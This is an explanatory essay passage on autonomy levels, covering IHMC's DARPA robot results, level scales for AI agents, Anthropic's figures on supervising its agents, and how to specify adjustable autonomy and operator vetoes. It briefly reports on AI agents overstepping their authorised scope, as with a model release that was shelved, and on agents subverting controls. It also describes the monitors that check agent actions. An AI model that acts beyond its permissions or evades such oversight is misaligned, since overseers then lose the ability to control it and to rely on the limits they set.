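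IHMC finished second against 16 other teams, according to Johnson (2015). The team's final report, *Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response with a Humanoid Robot* (2017), gives no total score but openly describes the failures. The team had decided at the outset to skip driving, and it scored nothing on the ladder, which it had never practised. Many of its difficulties were with hardware. The robot's hands broke so often that the team replaced some of them with simple hooks, and errors in the joint sensors made the arm appear in the wrong place on the operator's screen.

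The robot also fell during the valve task. The team knew that the robot's right knee was weak and that it had to stand up from a squat before walking, but forgot. Interdependence analysis should help catch this kind of mistake, since the robot's software had the joint angles it needed to warn the operator or refuse the step.

In the 2015 Finals, teams had one hour to complete eight tasks, with one run on each of two days. On the first day, IHMC earned seven of eight points, but its robot fell twice. The first fall came on a pile of cinder blocks, when the operator had the robot take a long step down without the right settings. The second came on the stairs, and IHMC attributes it to haste, a programming bug and probably damage from the first fall. On the second day, the robot completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and the team won second place and $1 million. Only three teams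 completed every task within the hour, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

Between the two days, the team fixed the bug, changed how the robot climbed stairs and chose to go slowly, but kept the same design method. Much of the difference between two falls on the first day and none on the second therefore came from pace, practice and one corrected error. This makes it harder to judge a team's design method by its placing.

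### How much coactive design explains

In their 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues call the virtual competition "an excellent evaluation of the relative effectiveness of different approaches" to designing such systems. It was a better test than most competitions in that every team operated the same simulated robot, so nobody could win by building a better one. The Finals allow a similar comparison among the several teams that used the real Atlas, of which IHMC finished first. The overall winner, the Korean institute KAIST, used its own robot, which could roll on flat floors as well as walk.

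But a competition has no control group. Teams chose their own methods and also differed in talent, money and preparation. IHMC itself gives other reasons for its success, any of which could also have helped a team that did not design for interdependence. Would-be operators had to earn full marks repeatedly in practice and requalify whenever the software changed. The team built extra practice courses with steeper hills and stickier mud. It also wrote its software so that one program could crash and restart without bringing the robot down, which IHMC calls "a major reason for our success."

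Other successful teams arrived at similar designs. According to The Robot Report, Tony Stentz, the leader of Carnegie Mellon's third-placed team, Tartan Rescue, said it used a similar method to IHMC's in the Finals. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected accounts from many of the teams and found a "surprising amount of commonality" in how they used autonomy, especially among the best Atlas teams. No robot was fully autonomous or fully under manual control. Operators pointed out objects, the robots planned their own steps and kept their own balance, and people could usually correct a footstep.

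These findings support the idea of interdependence but weaken the claim that designing for it requires a special method. If the top teams all let the operator correct the robot's footsteps, doing so may well be useful, but it can't explain why IHMC beat the others. The amount of automation can't explain it either, for the same reason.

Atkeson and colleagues belonged to a rival team, WPI-CMU, and relied on what teams volunteered about themselves. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that WPI-CMU's robot scored 14 points out of 16 over the two days of the Finals without a fall or a reset; IHMC's scored 15 with two falls. WPI-CMU had given its robot a detector that froze it when it was about to push itself over, which gave the operator time to step in. Johnson and colleagues would recognise this as support for interdependence, although Atkeson and colleagues present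 it as early error detection. A rescue service that couldn't send anyone in to pick up a fallen robot might prefer WPI-CMU's robot despite its lower score.

All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues conclude that research on how people and robots interact is the most cost-effective way to improve performance, which agrees with the general argument for coactive design. But they want to minimise the information on the screen and the operator's choices, and suggest that the best interface may be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. IHMC's operator, by contrast, had several ways to do most things and needed months of practice to use them well.

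IHMC addressed operator error partly by adding a co-pilot, who read from a checklist of past mistakes during the Finals while two more people planned the run. The team says its data show that a co-pilot can prevent many failures. Coactive design encourages this kind of soft interdependence, but here it is between two people, and it increases the number of staff each robot needs.

### Tests by other people

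Researchers outside IHMC observed the operators at both events that used real robots. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) covers the second event, and Boston Engineering (2022) describes both studies. Every team had built its own controls, interface and autonomy, so observers can compare the teams but can't separate the effect of a design method from the effects of their other differences.

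More recent work has mostly extended the method. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman collected only opinions on their version of the table, and Catholijn Jonker co-invented coactive design, so the test was not fully independent. Tai's suggestions for a table without colours, and the method for collaborative robots that adds a second kind of analysis, are signs that engineers elsewhere find the approach worth adapting. IHMC's own later software lets an operator pause an automatic behaviour, correct a footstep and resume. The team says this increases speed and reliability but gives no figures with the claim. NASA and several research groups have adopted IHMC's software, but this is better evidence for the quality of its walking controller than for the team's design method.

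None of these studies and competitions compared interdependence analysis with level-based design under controlled conditions. On this evidence, interdependence analysis is no better supported than the scales it is meant to replace, and there is less evidence for it than the 18 experiments on levels provide, flawed as they are. Engineers have a good argument for using the interdependence analysis table and the example of a team that used it and did very well, but no estimate of how much it would improve their robot.

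Interdependence analysis is a method for designers, so a fair comparison would be expensive. The experimenter would have to recruit whole design teams, train half of them in interdependence analysis and the other half in a procedure based on levels, and give them all the same robot and the same time. Operators from outside the teams should then run the resulting systems, with faults that no team knew about in advance. Teams also differ widely for other reasons. The top nine scores in the Virtual Robotics Challenge had a standard deviation of about 9 points out of 60. With that much variation, an experiment would need more than 50 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 5 points, and about 15 in each group for an advantage of 10. Nobody is likely to run such an experiment with humanoid robots, but a university could do it with student teams, a simulator and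 a task as small as Blocks World.

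## Autonomy levels for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers and companies have written several level scales for AI agents. An agent here is a program built on a language model that can act through tools, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages. Agents are a good test of the critique of levels because a user can often change an agent's permissions with a single setting, and its logs record what people do next.

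### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the role that the developer leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | Do the work and call on the agent for help |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
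| L3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Pause the agent and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or refuse certain actions, supply passwords |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At L2, she edits the agent's plan, gives it the reports to read and does the data analysis herself. At L3, she comments on the plan and the agent rewrites it. At L4, the agent picks the datasets and asks for her help mainly when it can't continue without something, such as a password. At L5, she gets a finished report.

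The model and its tools are the same at every level, so the levels rank how much the agent is permitted to do rather than how capable it is. That largely answers the complaint that a single number mixes self-sufficiency with self-directedness. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has less autonomy and more agency.

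The user's involvement has several parts that can change independently. From L1 to L5, Feng and colleagues vary who plans, whether the user can take over, and when the agent contacts her. A developer could build an agent that plans everything and contacts the user only about passwords, as at L4, but lets her take over at any moment, as at L2. Neither level describes both how rarely this agent consults the user and her ability to take over.

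A level also doesn't show whether a person is involved. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as the user if it made the request. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a medical agent and the two work on the answer together, the medical agent is at L2 even if no person sees the exchange.

Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation that assigns an agent's level according to the help it needs to reach a chosen success rate on a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks alone, and counts as L5 if it reaches that rate. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and so on until the agent reaches the rate.

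This procedure makes the rating depend on capability again. Suppose an agent never consults anyone, and succeeds at 80% of its tasks alone and 95% with advice. It is at L5 if the required success rate is 75%, but might be at L3 if the required rate is 90%, although its permissions are the same. An auditor who saw only the L3 rating would wrongly conclude that the agent consults its user. The evaluation also produces a record of how the user was involved, which would be a better guide to the agent's design if it distinguished help the agent requested from help it needed but did not request.

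### The levels behind Anthropic's index

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research and development its own AI performs. The company rates tasks on the Automation Levels (AL) scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, AL0 means no AI involvement, while at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no person in the loop.

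In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. It rated more than 90% at AL3 or above and none at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that it is risky to have AI systems evaluate work done by AI.

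The AL scale ranks how the AI and the person actually shared the work, which may differ from what the AI could do or was allowed to do. Rating tasks separately addresses the Defense Science Board's objection to giving a whole vehicle a single number. Epoch AI had argued for this kind of detail because the standard US database of about 1,000 jobs describes tasks too broadly to track the automation of AI research.

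The weak point in the definition of AL4 is the word "supervises", which covers both a researcher who reads every line of code and one who glances at the final chart. Anthropic therefore reports oversight separately. In August, about 30,000 agents worked on its most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked all their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people.

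These figures can't be worked out from the 26%, and they matter more to someone who wants to know whether people could stop a bad experiment. Yet the 26% was what made the news, as in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also favours using several measures, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert controls, partly because oversight may not keep pace with automation.

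### Four grades instead of one

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe an agent by a profile of four properties, each graded from 0 to 5: autonomy (its capacity to act without outside direction), efficacy (its power to affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated its goals can be), and generality (the range of tasks it can do). They graded four systems from 2025 or earlier.

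| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles rank only some pairs of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 in every column, and Waymo's car is higher than AlphaGo in all four. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, the car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a narrower range of tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up the grades, because they want each one to inform a different decision. Autonomy bears on how closely to monitor an agent, and efficacy on what safety measures to require. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the agent is pursuing the right aim. Generality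 helps a regulator decide whether rules for one industry are enough.

Some problems of one-dimensional scales recur within the individual dimensions. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change with how much its environment matters, and its grades are in effect the sum of the two ranks. An agent with complete control of a simulation and a machine with slight influence on the physical world both get a 3. Someone worried about injuries would not treat these as equal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting.

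The autonomy column adapts the SAE driving levels and, like them, mixes role with conditions, since grade 4 means doing all tasks "in certain circumstances." It also mixes the agent's capability with the person's duties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, but grade 2 requires the person to be ready to take control at any time. It is also unsettled whether four columns are enough. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, compiles its own list of attributes, including temporal coherence, which concerns an agent's memory.

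### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it was working.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
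| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users as a group more often let the agent run without approving each action, and they also interrupt it more often. The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, though Anthropic's post gives no sample size for these two comparisons. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one beforehand, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

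On a scale of user involvement, approving fewer actions moves a user down, while interrupting more often moves the user up. Suppose one programmer approves 30 commands in an hour and never interrupts, while another approves none but watches the screen and corrects the agent twice. To place both on one scale, someone has to decide how many approvals equal one interruption. As with the scan reader and the drug pump, the answer depends on which danger worries that person most.

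Level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes, roughly describes the permission the second programmer has given. But a third programmer who switches on automatic approval and goes to lunch has given the same permission, so she gets the same level even though nobody is watching.

The study doesn't establish that experience causes the change. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February averaged about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic also notes that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Since approval and interruption are separate averages, the extra interruptions could come from sessions without automatic approval. Comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without it would test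 Anthropic's explanation. The pattern may also be weaker in law or medicine, where checking an agent's work is harder than running a program to see if it works.

Anthropic has since made auto mode, which replaces manual review, the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, but when users approve almost every prompt, an approval is poor evidence that they read it. The new default also makes later usage figures harder to interpret, because an agent may now run without step-by-step approval even if its user never chose that.

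### Freedom granted and freedom taken

An agent may do less or more without asking than its settings and instructions allow. For example, if a user lets an agent change any file in one folder, it might change three files and then ask about the fourth, or it might change a file in another folder because that was the quickest way to finish. An autonomy level based only on the user's permission would be the same in both cases.

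Claude Code often uses less autonomy than its user allows. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, but its questions reduce how much it decides alone, even when the user has approved everything in advance.

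The length of its turns also suggests a gap between ability and use. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic infers that capability was not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. It concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an agent is in practice. If so, a level assigned to the model alone before use can't establish how autonomous the agent will be.

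Taking too much freedom is the more dangerous error. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). How far a user can rely on a limit depends on what enforces it. An agent that the operating system confines to one folder has to defeat a security control to get out, whereas an agent confined only by its instructions stays inside only if the model follows them. An L3 agent could have either kind of limit.

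### Comparing agents by a published level

A hospital choosing among 40 agents can't study every agent's logs, and the developers might not share them. A published autonomy level would at least let the hospital rule out agents that give its staff too small a role. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for this purpose. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body would test the claim before issuing the certificate.

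The certificate would improve on the SAE levels in two ways. It would come from someone other than the manufacturer, and the tests would cover the autonomy an agent exercises as well as the autonomy its developer intended. Auditors could also focus on long-term planning at L4 and L5, and at L2 and L3 on the agent's judgement about when to ask the user. The drawback is that the certificate would need frequent renewal, since a new tool can invalidate it, though Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker procedure for minor updates.

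Comparison also requires everyone to use the same scale, which they don't yet. *Defining AI Agents* sets Feng and colleagues' levels, which describe the user's role, beside a scale that describes the AI's role. On the AI scale, level 2 is the consultant and level 3 the collaborator, the reverse of their order on Feng and colleagues' scale. "AL4" is also ambiguous, because it is the second-highest level of the scale Anthropic used but the highest in *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026). The metamodel condenses four dimensions of authority, which it presents as non-redundant, into five levels. If each dimension had only two settings, human or AI, there would be 16 combinations, and a scale that switched one dimension at a time from human to AI would include only five of them.

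Regulators and companies may also want to use levels to set safeguards. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to sort agents by risk and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. This is a sensible starting point because fewer people are there to catch mistakes at those levels, but autonomy and risk can diverge widely. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 agent actions from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks of whether a computer system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but a rule based on autonomy alone would put stricter controls on the system checks than on the chemical handling.

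Feng and colleagues give a similar warning about agents that can earn money on their own. If an L4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the two are about equally risky. A law requiring human approval might achieve little if people approve nearly everything. Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often, but its figure of 97% is a good reason to take the advice seriously.

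## How to specify adjustable autonomy as a means of control

Adjustable autonomy lets a person change what a machine may do while it is running. Whether this gives the person control depends on details that a level number leaves out. Suppose a supervisor tells the operator of the footstep-planning robot to "move from Level 5 to Level 6" on the ten-line list. The robot would then stop waiting for her approval and give her a limited time to veto each plan. The instruction doesn't specify whether the new level applies to the route, the footsteps or the robot's hands. It also doesn't specify how long she has, what she will see during that time, or whether the robot may go back to Level 5 by itself.

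The change also affects what happens when the operator doesn't answer: the robot stays where it is at Level 5 but starts walking at Level 6. An operator who is busy on the radio, or whose screen has frozen, therefore in effect accepts every plan at Level 6.

Johnson and colleagues worked extensively on adjustable autonomy before they developed coactive design. They say the main challenge of adjustable autonomy is identifying what to adjust and when, and that it is hard to predict how a change will affect the rest of the system.

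### Capabilities, permissions and obligations

In a 2004 paper on the dimensions of adjustable autonomy, Bradshaw and five co-authors separated what a machine is able to do from what rules permit or require it to do. Drawing partly on that paper, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, name three things that a designer can adjust:

- capabilities, such as access to information or to other agents;
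- permissions, meaning the actions that the machine may take without a person;
- obligations, meaning the tasks that people have assigned to it.

A supervisor who asks for "more autonomy" could want the robot to have a map of the building, walk without approval, or be responsible for searching a whole floor. Each calls for different precautions. Somebody has to check that the map is up to date, the operator needs a way to stop a robot that walks without approval, and a robot searching a whole floor has to report which rooms it has finished.

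Changing one of them often means changing another. A robot that must search the floor but may not open doors will get stuck in the corridor. Permission to cross debris is dangerous if the robot can't recognise a loose plank, which is the over-trust that Bradshaw et al. later described. Moving from Level 5 to Level 6 changes a permission, because the robot no longer needs approval before it walks. The move should also oblige the robot to show the operator each plan early enough for her to judge it, but the ten-line list includes only a limit on her time.

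### Seven entries for one adjustment

A fuller instruction would fill in the following template for each adjustment.

| Entry | What the designer writes down |
|---|---|
| Function and context | The piece of work that the change affects, and the conditions in which it applies |
| What changes | The capability, permission or obligation, before and after |
| Who may trigger it | The people or software that may make the change or reverse it, and on what grounds |
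| Observability, predictability and directability (OPD) | What each party must be able to see, anticipate and influence before, during and after the change |
| Time needed | How long it takes to deliver the information, judge it and act on it, compared with the time available |
| New dependencies | What each party now needs from the other that it did not need before |
| No response | What the machine does if the person or the link is silent |

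The template overlaps with the work of Methnani and colleagues, who classify systems by which aspects of autonomy vary, who varies them, how, why and when. They also discuss cases where a person doesn't answer, but not as a separate dimension. The entries for OPD and new dependencies come from coactive design.

The context includes moral as well as technical conditions. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, the roboticist David Abbink gives the example of a car that drives itself on the motorway until a motorcyclist suddenly crosses in front of it and the person has to take over. He proposes a "moral operational design domain," based on the situations in which a person is needed. For the walking robot, rubble that may cover a survivor could be outside this domain even if the robot can cross it without falling.

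The entry for triggers matters most when the machine can change the setting itself, because the designer then has to program the conditions, and reasonable people may choose opposite ones. If only a person can change the setting, she needs enough information to know when to do it. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) mentions, among other triggers, a car that switches back to manual when it detects that the driver is distracted. Methnani and colleagues, by contrast, think it desirable for a system to trigger a transfer of control when the person is unresponsive or under extreme stress. Camera footage of a driver staring at her phone could therefore justify a change in either direction. Returning control to her might bring her attention back to the road, or it might leave nobody driving. The designer has to write down the reason for the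 trigger along with the trigger, so that somebody can check whether the change serves that reason.

Designers can measure how long a person needs to intervene. According to de Winter and colleagues, a car that lets its driver do other things would have to warn her early enough to return to the task, and researchers typically discuss warnings of 10 to 30 seconds. De Winter and colleagues also mention a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, may act when a collision is only 0.8 seconds away. Offering the driver a veto would be pointless because no one could judge a proposal to brake in that time.

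Methnani and colleagues warn that the person may not respond to a request, and note that neglect is more tolerable when the risk is low. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets no reply from its owner can carry on cleaning, but a robot on a pile of rubble needs a rule, worked out in advance, for what to do when no one replies.

### A ten-second veto over a slow link

Suppose the robot sends the operator each footstep plan with a picture of the ground, and starts walking ten seconds later unless she vetoes the plan. Suppose also that the plan and picture total one megabit. At one megabit per second, they take one second to arrive and leave her nearly nine to judge the plan. At 100 kilobits per second, they take ten seconds and arrive just as the robot starts walking.

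The link also has a delay, which counts twice because the plan has to reach her and her veto has to reach the robot. If the clock starts when the robot begins to send the plan, the time she has to judge it is

*judging time = window − (size of plan ÷ data rate) − 2 × delay.*

The table applies this to the good and bad states of the link at the DARPA Trials, assuming that the stated delay applies in each direction and that the veto contains almost no data.

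| Link | Whole plan on her screen | Last moment to send a veto | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second, 0.1 s delay | 1.1 s | 9.9 s | 8.8 s |
| 100 kilobits per second, 1 s delay | 11 s | 9 s | None (2 s too late) |

In the bad state, the robot is already walking when the operator first sees the whole plan, and even an instant veto reaches it two seconds after it starts. She has lost control over where it puts its feet, although nobody has changed a setting. The robot is still at Level 6 of the ten-level scale because it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts.

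In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording, Level 6 requires that the human have plenty of time to stop the computer, so the robot arguably leaves Level 6 when the link deteriorates. Choosing Level 6 on a menu therefore doesn't ensure that the robot operates at Level 6. Someone still has to work out how much time is plenty, and what the robot should do when there is less.

The DARPA contests used such links deliberately. Communications of the ACM reported that the organisers degraded communications at the Trials because a real disaster would do the same. *VRC Tech Guide*, a draft of the rules for the earlier virtual contest, allowed for data rates as low as 32 kilobits per second, at which the plan would take 31 seconds to arrive. Fast links can fail too. According to IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, robots working inside the building at the Finals could send 300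 megabits per second, except during blackouts, when nothing got through. The plan would normally arrive in about three thousandths of a second, but no veto could work if a blackout outlasted the window.

Even when the link works well, the operator can lose her veto if she has too much to do. Suppose she needs five seconds to judge a plan and supervises two robots, each with its own link in the good state. If both plans appear at once, she finishes judging the second after ten seconds, but she must send any veto within 8.8 seconds. Giving her the second robot would halve the company's staff costs per robot and weaken her control over both, without changing either robot's level of automation.

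### Rewriting the rule

The simplest remedy is a longer window. To leave five seconds for judging in the bad state, the robot would have to wait 17 seconds, and it would wait just as long in the good state, where a little over six seconds would be enough. If the robot instead sent only the footsteps and small pictures of the patches it considers doubtful, the plan might shrink to 100 kilobits and leave her seven seconds even on the bad link. But she would no longer see the patches that the robot wrongly considers safe, where it most needs her help.

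Under a better rule, the robot starts its ten-second wait when it receives confirmation from the operator's computer that the whole plan is on her screen. Her veto takes as long to reach the robot as the confirmation does, so she has ten seconds to send it on either link. However, the robot waits about 11 seconds per plan on the good link and 22 on the bad one. Over twenty plans, the waits on the bad link would use up more than seven minutes of a 30-minute task.

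| Entry | Rule for a footstep veto |
|---|---|
| Function and context | Placing footsteps on debris while the robot stands on both feet. The rule does not cover balance, or rubble where someone may be trapped |
| What changes | The robot gains permission to start a plan without approval and an obligation to show the whole plan first. Its capabilities stay the same |
| Who may trigger it | Only the operator can switch from approval to veto. Either the operator or the robot can switch back |
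| OPD before | The plan and the ground are on her screen, with a countdown, and she can move a footstep or refuse the plan |
| OPD during | She sees which step the robot is taking and can tell it to stop at the next stable position |
| OPD after | The robot reports where its feet are and which steps differed from the plan |
| Time needed | Ten seconds after the robot receives confirmation, provided that trials show operators can judge a plan in that time |
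| New dependencies | The robot needs the confirmation, and the operator needs to know why a pause is longer than usual |
| No response | Without confirmation, the robot stays put and tries again. After two plans with no input from the operator, it asks for approval |

Under the row for triggers, the robot can switch itself back to approval but not to the veto rule. If it switches to approval without the operator noticing, she loses some time because it is waiting for an answer she thinks it doesn't need. If it could switch itself to the veto rule, she might think it was waiting while it prepared to walk. This asymmetry wouldn't suit every machine. A car on a motorway can't simply wait for an answer, so its designer has to specify a safe manoeuvre instead.

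The conditions during the walk still depend on the link. In the bad state, the operator sees each step a second late, and her stop command takes another second to arrive. If the robot takes a step every two seconds, it will take at least one more step before it can respond. A designer who filled in this row might limit plans to three or four steps when the link is slow, so that a mistake the operator notices late can't carry the robot far into the debris.

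One weakness of the rewritten rule is that displaying a plan doesn't prove anyone is looking at it. The designer could require the operator to tap the screen before the clock starts, but an operator who has to tap once for every plan might as well approve it. The more a veto depends on evidence of attention, the closer it comes to Level 5. A veto is still useful where most plans are good and a missed mistake does little harm. For debris that could break the robot's leg, it may be better to keep requiring approval and accept the slower pace.

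### Tracking and tracing

Filling in the template also helps show whether a system meets the two conditions of meaningful human control. One of them, tracking, requires the robot to respond to the relevant human reasons. Suppose the operator hears over the radio that a survivor may be under the next pile of rubble. The footstep planner checks only whether the ground will hold, so her veto is the only way to make the robot respond to this information. Under the original rule, she can use her veto on the good link but not on the bad one. The OPD and time entries therefore determine whether the robot can track her reasons. The context entry can cover reasons that the designer foresaw, by requiring approval wherever someone may be trapped.

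Tracing requires someone who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. If the robot walks onto the rubble before the operator has seen the plan, an investigator might still blame her because she formally had a veto. De Winter and colleagues cite a study by Beckers and colleagues (2022) that illustrates this danger. Respondents blamed the driver, rather than the manufacturer or the legislator, for a crash after a sudden automation failure, which the driver could have prevented only by being aware of the situation. A written rule would name whoever chose the ten-second window and decided to treat silence as consent, and that person is more responsible than an operator who received the plan too late.

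Methnani and colleagues make the stronger claim that variable autonomy, their term for adjustable autonomy, ensures meaningful human control. In their view, such a system can work only if its designers first decide who can do which task, who may transfer control to whom, and what information each person needs. Deciding this openly makes people accountable and the system easier to inspect. They also point out that having a person present isn't enough, since she may have too little information or no way to influence the part of the system that matters.

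Methnani and colleagues give the example of the Apple Card, a credit card whose lending system Goldman Sachs supplied. Some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands, sometimes despite having better credit scores. When customers complained, Apple's representatives could say only that an algorithm had decided, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to customers. Methnani and colleagues suggest giving named employees the information and authority to explain a contested decision and, if it proves biased, to take over from the algorithm.

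In this case, switching from automatic to manual would not have been enough. Apple's representatives couldn't see into Goldman Sachs's system, so they would have needed observability first to make decisions without guessing. An applicant's complaint could be the trigger, a trained employee could be allowed to change the limit, and the case could go to a manager if no one responded within ten days.

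But the claim that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control is too strong. A robot with a menu for Levels 5 and 6 has variable autonomy in the ordinary sense, even if its designer never considered the link, the radio or the survivor. The control comes from the decisions that Methnani and colleagues describe, and an engineer can build the menu without making them. The researchers did not test their proposal on the credit system and left quantitative analysis for later work. Verhagen (2024) proposes a way to test such claims for firefighting teams of people and robots. The method measures traceability from what people do and say during and after a simulation, then uses interviews to find out why the results were good or bad. A similar test could show whether operators with the rewritten veto understand what they are responsible for, which is not clear from the specification alone.

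### Trading control or sharing it

With a veto, the operator and robot trade control in steps: the robot plans, the operator judges the plan, and the robot walks. They could instead share control continuously. De Winter and colleagues compare trading and sharing control in driving, with de Winter arguing for trading and co-author Abbink for sharing.

The shared control they discuss is haptic, which means it works through touch. A motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the automation's target path, and the driver can follow the push or resist it without switching the automation off. In traded control, the system steers until the driver takes over or the system returns control to her. Drivers can combine the two, for example by sharing the steering while adaptive cruise control handles the speed.

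Abbink's main argument is that a driver who always has her hands on the wheel never has to get back into the task. She feels what the automation is about to do and notices when it is wrong. In a simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while those with traded control reacted too late. If this result holds on real roads, sharing solves much of the problem of time, because the driver can act without waiting for a handover.

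De Winter replies that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. On a narrow road, drivers in one simulator study were on average 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster, at 113 instead of 106 kilometres per hour, which could cancel out the gain in safety. Designers can prevent the speeding by weakening the guidance above a set speed. Conflicts between the driver and the automation are harder to prevent, because the automation cannot always predict correctly what the driver intends. If it starts to overtake while she wants to stay in her lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions.

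The article concludes that traded control works better in simple environments and shared control in moderately complex ones. This hypothesis is sensible and fits the robot contest, where operators became more involved on difficult terrain, but de Winter and colleagues note that only a few studies have compared the two directly.

For a remote robot, communication delay limits the choice further. Sharing control through touch requires the operator and the software to sense each other's push almost immediately, so they can't share control of the robot's balance over a delayed link. They can still share the slower work of planning, with the operator dragging one footstep while the software adjusts the others.

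Shared control still needs a specification. The entry for what changes would state how strongly the wheel pushes, which can vary continuously. The entry for directability would state how much force the driver needs to override that push. The entry for no response is as important as before, because a driver who relaxes her grip has stopped sharing control, whether or not the car detects it. In one study of haptic steering, cars whose drivers let go of the wheel stayed on the road but kept to their lane relatively poorly.

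### The case for a few named modes

An operator can't read a nine-row table while a robot is crossing debris. A system that fully specifies every adjustment could also have so many possible settings that nobody knows which are active. These are good reasons to give operators a few named modes, even if levels are a poor theory of autonomy.

People have to learn modes before they can use them, which limits how many a designer can offer. But Flemisch and colleagues point out that a mode can carry more information than a level. A car that is pulling over because its driver hasn't responded is still highly automated, but in an emergency mode with its own rules. Their best-known example of named modes comes from horse riding. With a "tight rein" the rider guides the horse closely, and with a "loose rein" the horse does more by itself. Designers have applied both to automated driving. De Winter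 objects that riding takes considerable skill and injures many people, but a driver can understand which rein leaves her more to do without being good at riding.

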